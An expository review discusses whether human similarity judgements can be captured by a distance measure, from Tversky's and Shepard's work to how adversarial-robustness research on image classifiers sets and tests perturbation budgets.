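A distance in the strict mathematical sense, or metric, obeys three rules. An object is at distance zero from itself, and nothing is closer to it. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Going from a to c by way of b is never shorter than going directly, which is called the triangle inequality. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky questioned all three rules as descriptions of how people judge similarity.

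In one experiment that provides evidence against symmetry, 32 participants saw two block letters flash up one after the other on each trial and said whether they were the same. One letter was a standard that they knew in advance. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the other letter was contained in the standard, as F is contained in E, but only 12.4% of the time when the standard was contained in the other letter.

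Tversky explained such results by treating objects as sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A and B) − αf(A only) − βf(B only),

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. People focus on the object they are comparing with the standard, so its own distinctive features count for more, which makes α larger than β. Suppose the features are the straight lines in each letter, θ is 1, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. F and E share three lines, and E has one more. The similarity of F to E is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, but the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2.

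Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) provides an index for checking whether a given set of judgements is consistent with symmetry. Asymmetry also causes few problems in robustness testing, because a threat model starts from an original picture and limits how far the altered one may depart from it. Visual information fidelity (VIF) likewise treats one of its two pictures as the original.

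Context is a more serious problem. Tversky showed people a drawing of a neutral face and asked which of three other faces was most like it. Everybody saw the same frowning face and the same smiling face, but the third face varied. When the third face was smiling, 44% chose the frowning face and 42% chose the shared smiling face. When it was frowning, 12% chose the shared frowning face and 80% chose the smiling face. The third face changed how people grouped the others, and so which one seemed closest to the neutral face. A function that takes only two pictures as input can't produce both rankings.

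### The triangle inequality

In Tversky's 1977 example against the triangle inequality, adapted from William James, Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Tversky didn't regard this as a refutation, because ratings have no natural zero. If people rate three differences as 1, 1 and 5, the inequality fails, but adding 3 to every rating gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

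Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, therefore tested the triangle inequality together with the assumption that distances add up along a line. They used pictures and objects that vary in two separate attributes, including house plants, parallelograms and schematic faces. Items that differed in both attributes seemed more different than the two assumptions allow, given how different items seemed when only one attribute varied. They concluded that the two assumptions can't both hold for attributes of this kind.

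All ℓp distances with p ≥ 1 satisfy both assumptions, so the result counts against them even when they are applied to attributes that people notice instead of pixel values. It doesn't rule out a distance that obeys the triangle inequality but doesn't add up along lines.

A later experiment tested the triangle inequality more directly. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance. Under that assumption, the rule becomes

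sim(A, C) ≥ sim(A, B) × sim(B, C),

with similarity running from 0 to 1. If A and C each have a similarity of 0.7 to B, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.49.

The researchers asked 431 people to rate how similar pairs of countries or other items were. Random ratings would break the rule 25% of the time. People broke it significantly more often for 4 of 19 sets of three countries and for 10 of 21 sets of other items, such as razor, knife and fork. The researchers had picked sets that seemed likely to break the rule, so the experiment shows that violations occur but not how common they are. The result also depends on the exponential assumption. If similarity instead falls exponentially with the square of the distance, the rule allows much lower values of sim(A, C), and some violations could disappear.

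A robustness test doesn't need the triangle inequality, because an attack only requires a way to tell which pictures are within the budget and a way to move towards them. Some proofs and search methods do use the inequality, so giving it up has practical drawbacks.

### Shepard's case for a geometric account

Roger Shepard, a psychologist at Stanford University, defended the idea that similarity depends on distance, though in a psychological space rather than a space of pixels. In 1987 he proposed as a universal law that the tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls off, usually exponentially, with the distance between them in that space.

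The reasoning starts with an animal that finds one edible berry and has to guess which others are edible. Edible berries occupy a region of the psychological space, but the animal doesn't know the region's size or boundaries. In one dimension, if the region is 10 units long and the first berry is equally likely to lie anywhere in it, a berry 2 units away has an 80% chance of being inside, and one 5 units away has a 50% chance. For any single length, the chance falls in a straight line with distance. Averaging over many possible lengths gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens, much like an exponential.

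Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, with 120 pictures in each set and 605,019 judgements in total. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others judged how likely the second animal, fruit or vegetable was to have a made-up enzyme if the first had it. From each set of judgements, a computer placed the pictures in a four-dimensional space so that similar pictures were close together. An exponential curve then predicted similarity from distance with an average correlation of 0.96, after a correction for noise in the ratings.

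This is good evidence that a geometric account can describe averaged judgements of natural images, but it is less useful for robustness. The positions come from human judgements, so a newly attacked picture has no position in the space until people judge it or someone trains a model to predict its position. The pictures also showed different animals or plants rather than slightly altered versions of one photograph. And Marjieh and colleagues made the similarities symmetric before fitting the space, so their results can't count against Tversky's evidence of asymmetry.

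Participants' judgements also depended on the question they were asked. Similarity ratings correlated with judgements about the enzyme at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. A space that fits one kind of judgement may therefore fit another less well.

In a commentary on Shepard's work, Chater, Vitanyi and Stewart argue that his theory is about generalisation but his data are about confusion, or how often people mistake one thing for another. In robustness research, confusion is closer to indistinguishability, and generalisation is closer to sharing a category. Evidence that a distance predicts one doesn't establish that it predicts the other.

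*Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world* (Shepard, 2001) describes objects of one kind as forming a connected region in the space of possible objects. The region can be long, curved or narrow rather than a ball, so an object near its edge may be closer to an object of another kind than to most objects of its own kind.

### Letting the distance depend on the task or image

One reply to Tversky keeps the geometry but lets the distances change from task to task. Nosofsky (1988) describes placing a set of stimuli in a space based on people's identification errors, then using that space to predict how people would sort the stimuli in four categorisation tasks. The predictions assumed that selective attention could stretch or shrink the distances in each task.

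Suppose a red circle differs from a red square by 1 in shape and from a blue circle by 1 in colour. If a task gives colour a weight of 0.8 and shape a weight of 0.2, the red square is at distance 0.2 from the red circle and the blue circle is at 0.8. Swapping the weights makes the blue circle closer. Weighting features by task would also resolve the conflict between sorting animals by species and by colour.

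Yearsley and colleagues object that, without an independent way to predict the weights, researchers can only fit such explanations after the fact. Robustness tests face a similar risk, because researchers who could adjust the weights after seeing a classifier's errors could make almost any classifier look robust. They would therefore have to fix the weights for each task beforehand.

The budget can also depend on the image, for example by staying below ε*, the distance to the nearest image of another class. This avoids the problem in the blending argument, because the budget shrinks to zero as an image approaches the boundary with another class. But the ball may still contain unrecognisable images, because ε* depends only on images of other classes.

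Finding a safe budget for each image is harder than defining one. An attack that finds a label-changing image at distance r shows that ε* is at most r, but showing that a budget is safe requires proof that no such image lies within it. Even the exact ε* wouldn't help when a harmless change is larger than a harmful one.

Solving that problem requires a distance that varies with the image, for example by giving more weight to the gap that separates a 5 from a 6. If the distance can vary without restriction, a suitable measure always exists, because we can assign each original's acceptable pictures a distance of 0 and all other pictures a distance of 1. But this only restates people's judgements as numbers. A useful measure has to predict those judgements for pictures nobody has checked.

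### Which meaning of "similar" do the arguments affect?

Tramèr and colleagues' proof and the blending argument apply when "similar" means "in the same category". They rule out a continuous distance with one budget that gets every category boundary right, but they don't rule out distances that work for one task and near particular images. Context adds to the difficulty, because people's sense of which things belong together can change with the alternatives they see.

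None of the arguments rules out a distance that predicts when people can't tell two images apart. Tversky's letter experiment suggests that such a distance might have to be asymmetric, at least for brief glimpses. The stronger evidence against existing distances comes from experiments. For example, Sen and colleagues found that versions of one photograph with just-noticeable changes lie at different distances from the original, but a better distance could place them all equally far from it.

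A more basic problem arises when "similar" means "unsuspicious", because the viewer may have no original to compare the picture with. A suitable measure would have to compare a single picture with what the viewer expects to see. Those expectations depend on the setting, so a disguise that goes unnoticed at a carnival may raise suspicion at a bank.

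## What do researchers do without an agreed measure?

Without an agreed distance, researchers test classifiers in several ways. Some combine distances, or score a classifier on kinds of change it never trained on. Others ask people whether each attacked picture is a fair test, or work out what a real attacker could do. Many keep an ℓp budget but report other measures alongside it.

### Several threat models at once

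In a *union* of threat models, the attacker may choose a different kind of change for each picture, and the classifier has to withstand all of them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on whichever attack did the most harm to each training picture. Separate networks, each trained against one kind of change, kept 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 and 66.2% against ℓ1 changes of about 7.8. At best, a single network would therefore be expected to keep 66.2% against both, but theirs kept 61.1%. In most of their tests, covering several attacks added 5 to 10 percentage points of error.

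They proved that such a conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and thousands of weak features are each slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their sum matches the label about 98% of the time.

- An ℓ1 budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones.
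- An ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature but reverses the average of every weak one.

No classifier can do better than guessing against both attackers. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that real images may not behave this way, but their experiments show a milder version of the same conflict.

Better training recovers some of the lost accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) merges the attacks into one search. At each step, the search tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move from the current image, projects each into its own ball, and keeps the one that most increases the error. Training on this attack gave 47.0% accuracy against the union on CIFAR-10, compared with 40.6% for simpler ways of combining the attacks, and 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1%. The CIFAR-10 result isn't comparable with Tramèr and Boneh's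 61.1%, because Maini and colleagues used three balls and larger budgets.

Shirian and colleagues retested a network of this kind in 2026. It labelled 8,174 unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, about 1,300 fewer than an ordinary network of similar design. Their attacks fooled it on 12% to 13% of those pictures. But the attacks used an ℓ1 budget of 4, a third of the budget used in training, so the result doesn't update the figure for the union.

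A union also leaves out combinations of the changes it allows. Somebody who accepts a 30° rotation and faint noise separately would probably accept a 15° rotation with even fainter noise, but the union excludes it. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both ℓ∞ noise and rotations with shifts. Its accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but fell to 56.0% when the attacker could mix them, for example by using half the allowed amount of each.

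### What "and" and "or" can repair

Sharif and colleagues warned that combining flawed conditions may not remove their flaws. A union joins conditions with "or", so it can add pictures such as the rotated horse, but it also keeps every misleading picture that any one condition allows. The MNIST union that Maini and colleagues used contains the whole ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3. Hand edits within that ball turned about a quarter of the tested digits into different ones, and those edited digits stay in the union when the ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls are added.

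Requiring an image to meet several conditions at once can only shrink the set of allowed images. Shirian and colleagues, for example, cap the change to each colour value. With only an ℓ1 budget of 4, an attacker could switch four values from 0 to 1, but a cap of 16/255 forces the same total change to spread over at least 64 values. The cap excludes some conspicuous specks, but it can't add the rotated horse to the allowed set.

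Researchers could define several strict sets, each requiring a picture to meet every one of its conditions, and accept any picture that belongs to at least one set. They would still need evidence from people that each set contains only acceptable pictures.

### Attacks that the defence has not seen

A defender rarely knows which changes an attacker will try. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed six attacks to be used only for testing: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each effect instead of applying it at random. Light snowflakes with optimised intensity and direction did more damage than heavy random snow.

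For each attack A, a classifier's score is

100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A).

A score of 100 therefore means that the classifier does as well as networks trained specifically for that attack. The table shows some results on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the average over the six unseen attacks.

| Training | Accuracy, untouched | ℓ∞ score | Unseen attacks |
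|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Raising the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 improved the ℓ∞ score but made the network worse on unseen attacks and on untouched pictures. Someone choosing by the usual ℓ∞ test alone would have picked the wrong network. The best result in the table is only about half of what specialised training achieves.

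Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks outside the ℓp family, eighteen of them new. A larger set is harder to prepare for, but the attacks stop being unforeseen once they are public, so the test works only if defenders don't train on them. The benchmark also still relies on judgements of similarity, because Kang and colleagues had to set a maximum strength for every attack, and one of their two rules was to stop when the pictures began to confuse people.

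### Letting people decide which pictures count

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that used no distance measure. Classifiers would label each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain, and attackers could submit any picture, whether or not it began as a test image. An attack would succeed if the picture clearly showed one of the two and the classifier confidently labelled it as the other. To stop a classifier from always abstaining, the rules required it to label 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days would win the main prize.

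At least three people would judge each picture, and a single doubt would disqualify it. The object had to fill at least half the frame, with nothing cut off or hidden, and drawings and toys didn't count. Defenders could appeal to a review board, which could overrule the judges.

These rules discard pictures that people disagree about, which makes each successful attack convincing but limits the test to easy pictures. In Sharif and colleagues' studies, participants chose the right label for untouched CIFAR-10 pictures only 91% to 93% of the time. If three judges were each right 91% of the time and made independent mistakes, all three would be right on only 75% of pictures. Real mistakes cluster on hard pictures, so the rules would discard fewer pictures than this suggests, but the discarded ones would be those near a category boundary.

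*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* shows how the problem could arise in practice. The 2019 paper trained a network on the contest's images, allowing for rotations, shifts, resizing and more than 17 kinds of corruption. Some of the attacked bicycle images had obvious bird features. The paper counts "bicycle" as the correct answer for these images, but a strict panel might have rejected them.

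Paying people to judge attacks costs fairly little if they judge only finished ones. Sharif and colleagues paid each participant $1 for 25 labels. At that rate, three labels for each of 10,000 attacked pictures would cost about $1,200, not counting platform fees or the contest's longer questionnaire. Having people check every step of a 100-step attack would cost a hundred times as much. Brown and colleagues limited each team to ten submissions a day because people had to review them.

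In the contest, one confident mistake is enough to break a defence, so the result is how long the defence goes unbroken rather than its robust accuracy. This result can't show that one broken classifier is much better than another.

### Putting a person inside the search

Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, made human judgement part of the attack. Their method needs only the classifier's labels and works in rounds:

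1. Generate a small set of altered pictures at random.
2. Hide the ones that the classifier still labels as before.
3. Ask a person to pick those that look closest to the original.
4. Shift the random generator towards the picks, and repeat.

This suits people, who find it easier to say which picture is closer than to give a distance. But changing individual pixels took 100 to 180 rounds for a single picture. Changing only the overall strength of red, green and blue took three rounds, with five pictures chosen from up to twenty in each round.

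To measure how much people agree, the researchers showed twenty participants the same ten sets of pictures and asked them to pick the closest five in each. On average, a participant's choice differed from the group's by 0.73 picks. The five pictures with the smallest ℓ1 distance differed from the group's choice by 1.18 picks. Random picks from a full set of twenty would differ by about 3.7, so people agreed well with one another, and ℓ1 agreed with the group almost as well. Some sets had fewer than twenty pictures, which makes agreement easier.

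Salamati and colleagues also used the search on MNIST networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes. It succeeded in 46.7% to 83.3% of cases, compared with 0% to 36.7% for a one-step ℓ∞ attack. However, the one-step attack had to stay within the ℓ∞ limit used in training, while the search could exceed it as long as people still recognised the digit. The search's results therefore show that the networks fail on readable digits, but don't establish that they fail within the training limit.

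A person's ranking also has no natural cut-off between similar and different pictures. The search finds the closest-looking picture it can among those that fool the classifier, but that picture may still look quite different from the original.

### Starting from the attacker's situation

Gilmer and colleagues proposed starting with a real system and asking what its attackers want, what they can change and who will see the result. They described most defence papers as studying "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. They also questioned whether an error caused by a tiny change is a different security problem from any other error an attacker can find. For example, someone who wants to get past a filter can try pictures until one works.

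This objection is hard to answer if the purpose is security. It also makes it easier to choose a measure, because the limit can come from the task, as it did when Hu, Salay and colleagues based requirements on what people could still recognise. For example, a pirated film has to remain watchable, and checking that doesn't require a general theory of similarity.

Small-change tests are also useful for finding errors that no person would make. Tramèr and Boneh regard adversarial examples as a sign that networks learn superficial patterns in their data. Brown and colleagues add that a system that never made confident mistakes would also be safer against accidents. If an invisible change to an image changes its label from "dog" to "truck", the classifier is wrong, whether or not an attacker would make that change.

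The diagnosis also takes little work, since nobody has to relabel a picture that looks the same as before. But this only holds for budgets small enough that every label stays correct, and at the standard CIFAR-10 budget some attacked test images no longer match their labels. Although a failure reveals a real fault, a model that passes may still fail on the larger changes that an attacker could make.

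### Comparing an attack with harmless edits

Researchers can make a distance easier to interpret by comparing it with the distance for a familiar edit. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* makes this comparison for an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The mean LPIPS distance was 0.067 for the attack, 0.006 for resaving the picture as a high-quality JPEG, and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. By this measure, the attack changes a picture about as much as cropping and resizing it does, and about eleven times as much as resaving it.

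The choice of reference matters because LPIPS exaggerates small movements, as Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found with rotations. A crop can therefore get a high score without looking different, and an attack with the same score may be easier to see. JPEG compression leaves the content in place, so it is a stricter reference for added noise. The average also doesn't show the worst cases. The highest LPIPS distance for any attacked picture was 0.385, about five times the figure for the crop.

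On ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues found that a cap of 4/255 reduced one attack's median LPIPS distance by about 68% and its median DISTS distance by about 62%. Both distances also fell on the pictures where both versions of the attack succeeded, so the drop didn't come from comparing different pictures. They chose the cap by attack success alone, before looking at either measure. They still claim only lower measured distortion, not that people would fail to see the change. Sharif and colleagues recommended studies with people alongside any existing measure.

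### Tests for an acceptable measure

A proposed measure should come with a statement of which meaning of "similar" it is for. Its designers could then test whether it meets these conditions:

- **Harmless changes fit within the budget.** These include slight shifts, recompression and mixtures of small changes, if people accept them.
- **Misleading pictures stay outside, even under attack.** Researchers search the ball for pictures that shouldn't be there, and separate groups of people judge the originals and the altered versions.
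- **One budget, or a rule fixed in advance, works for every picture and kind of change.** The worst cases have to pass as well as the average.
- **The score doesn't depend on the classifier under test.** Two equally visible changes get similar scores, whichever network they were meant to fool.
- **The measure agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another.** The comparison uses the same pictures and the same question.
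- **An attack can search within the budget at a practical cost.** Otherwise, a high robust accuracy may only mean that the search was too weak.
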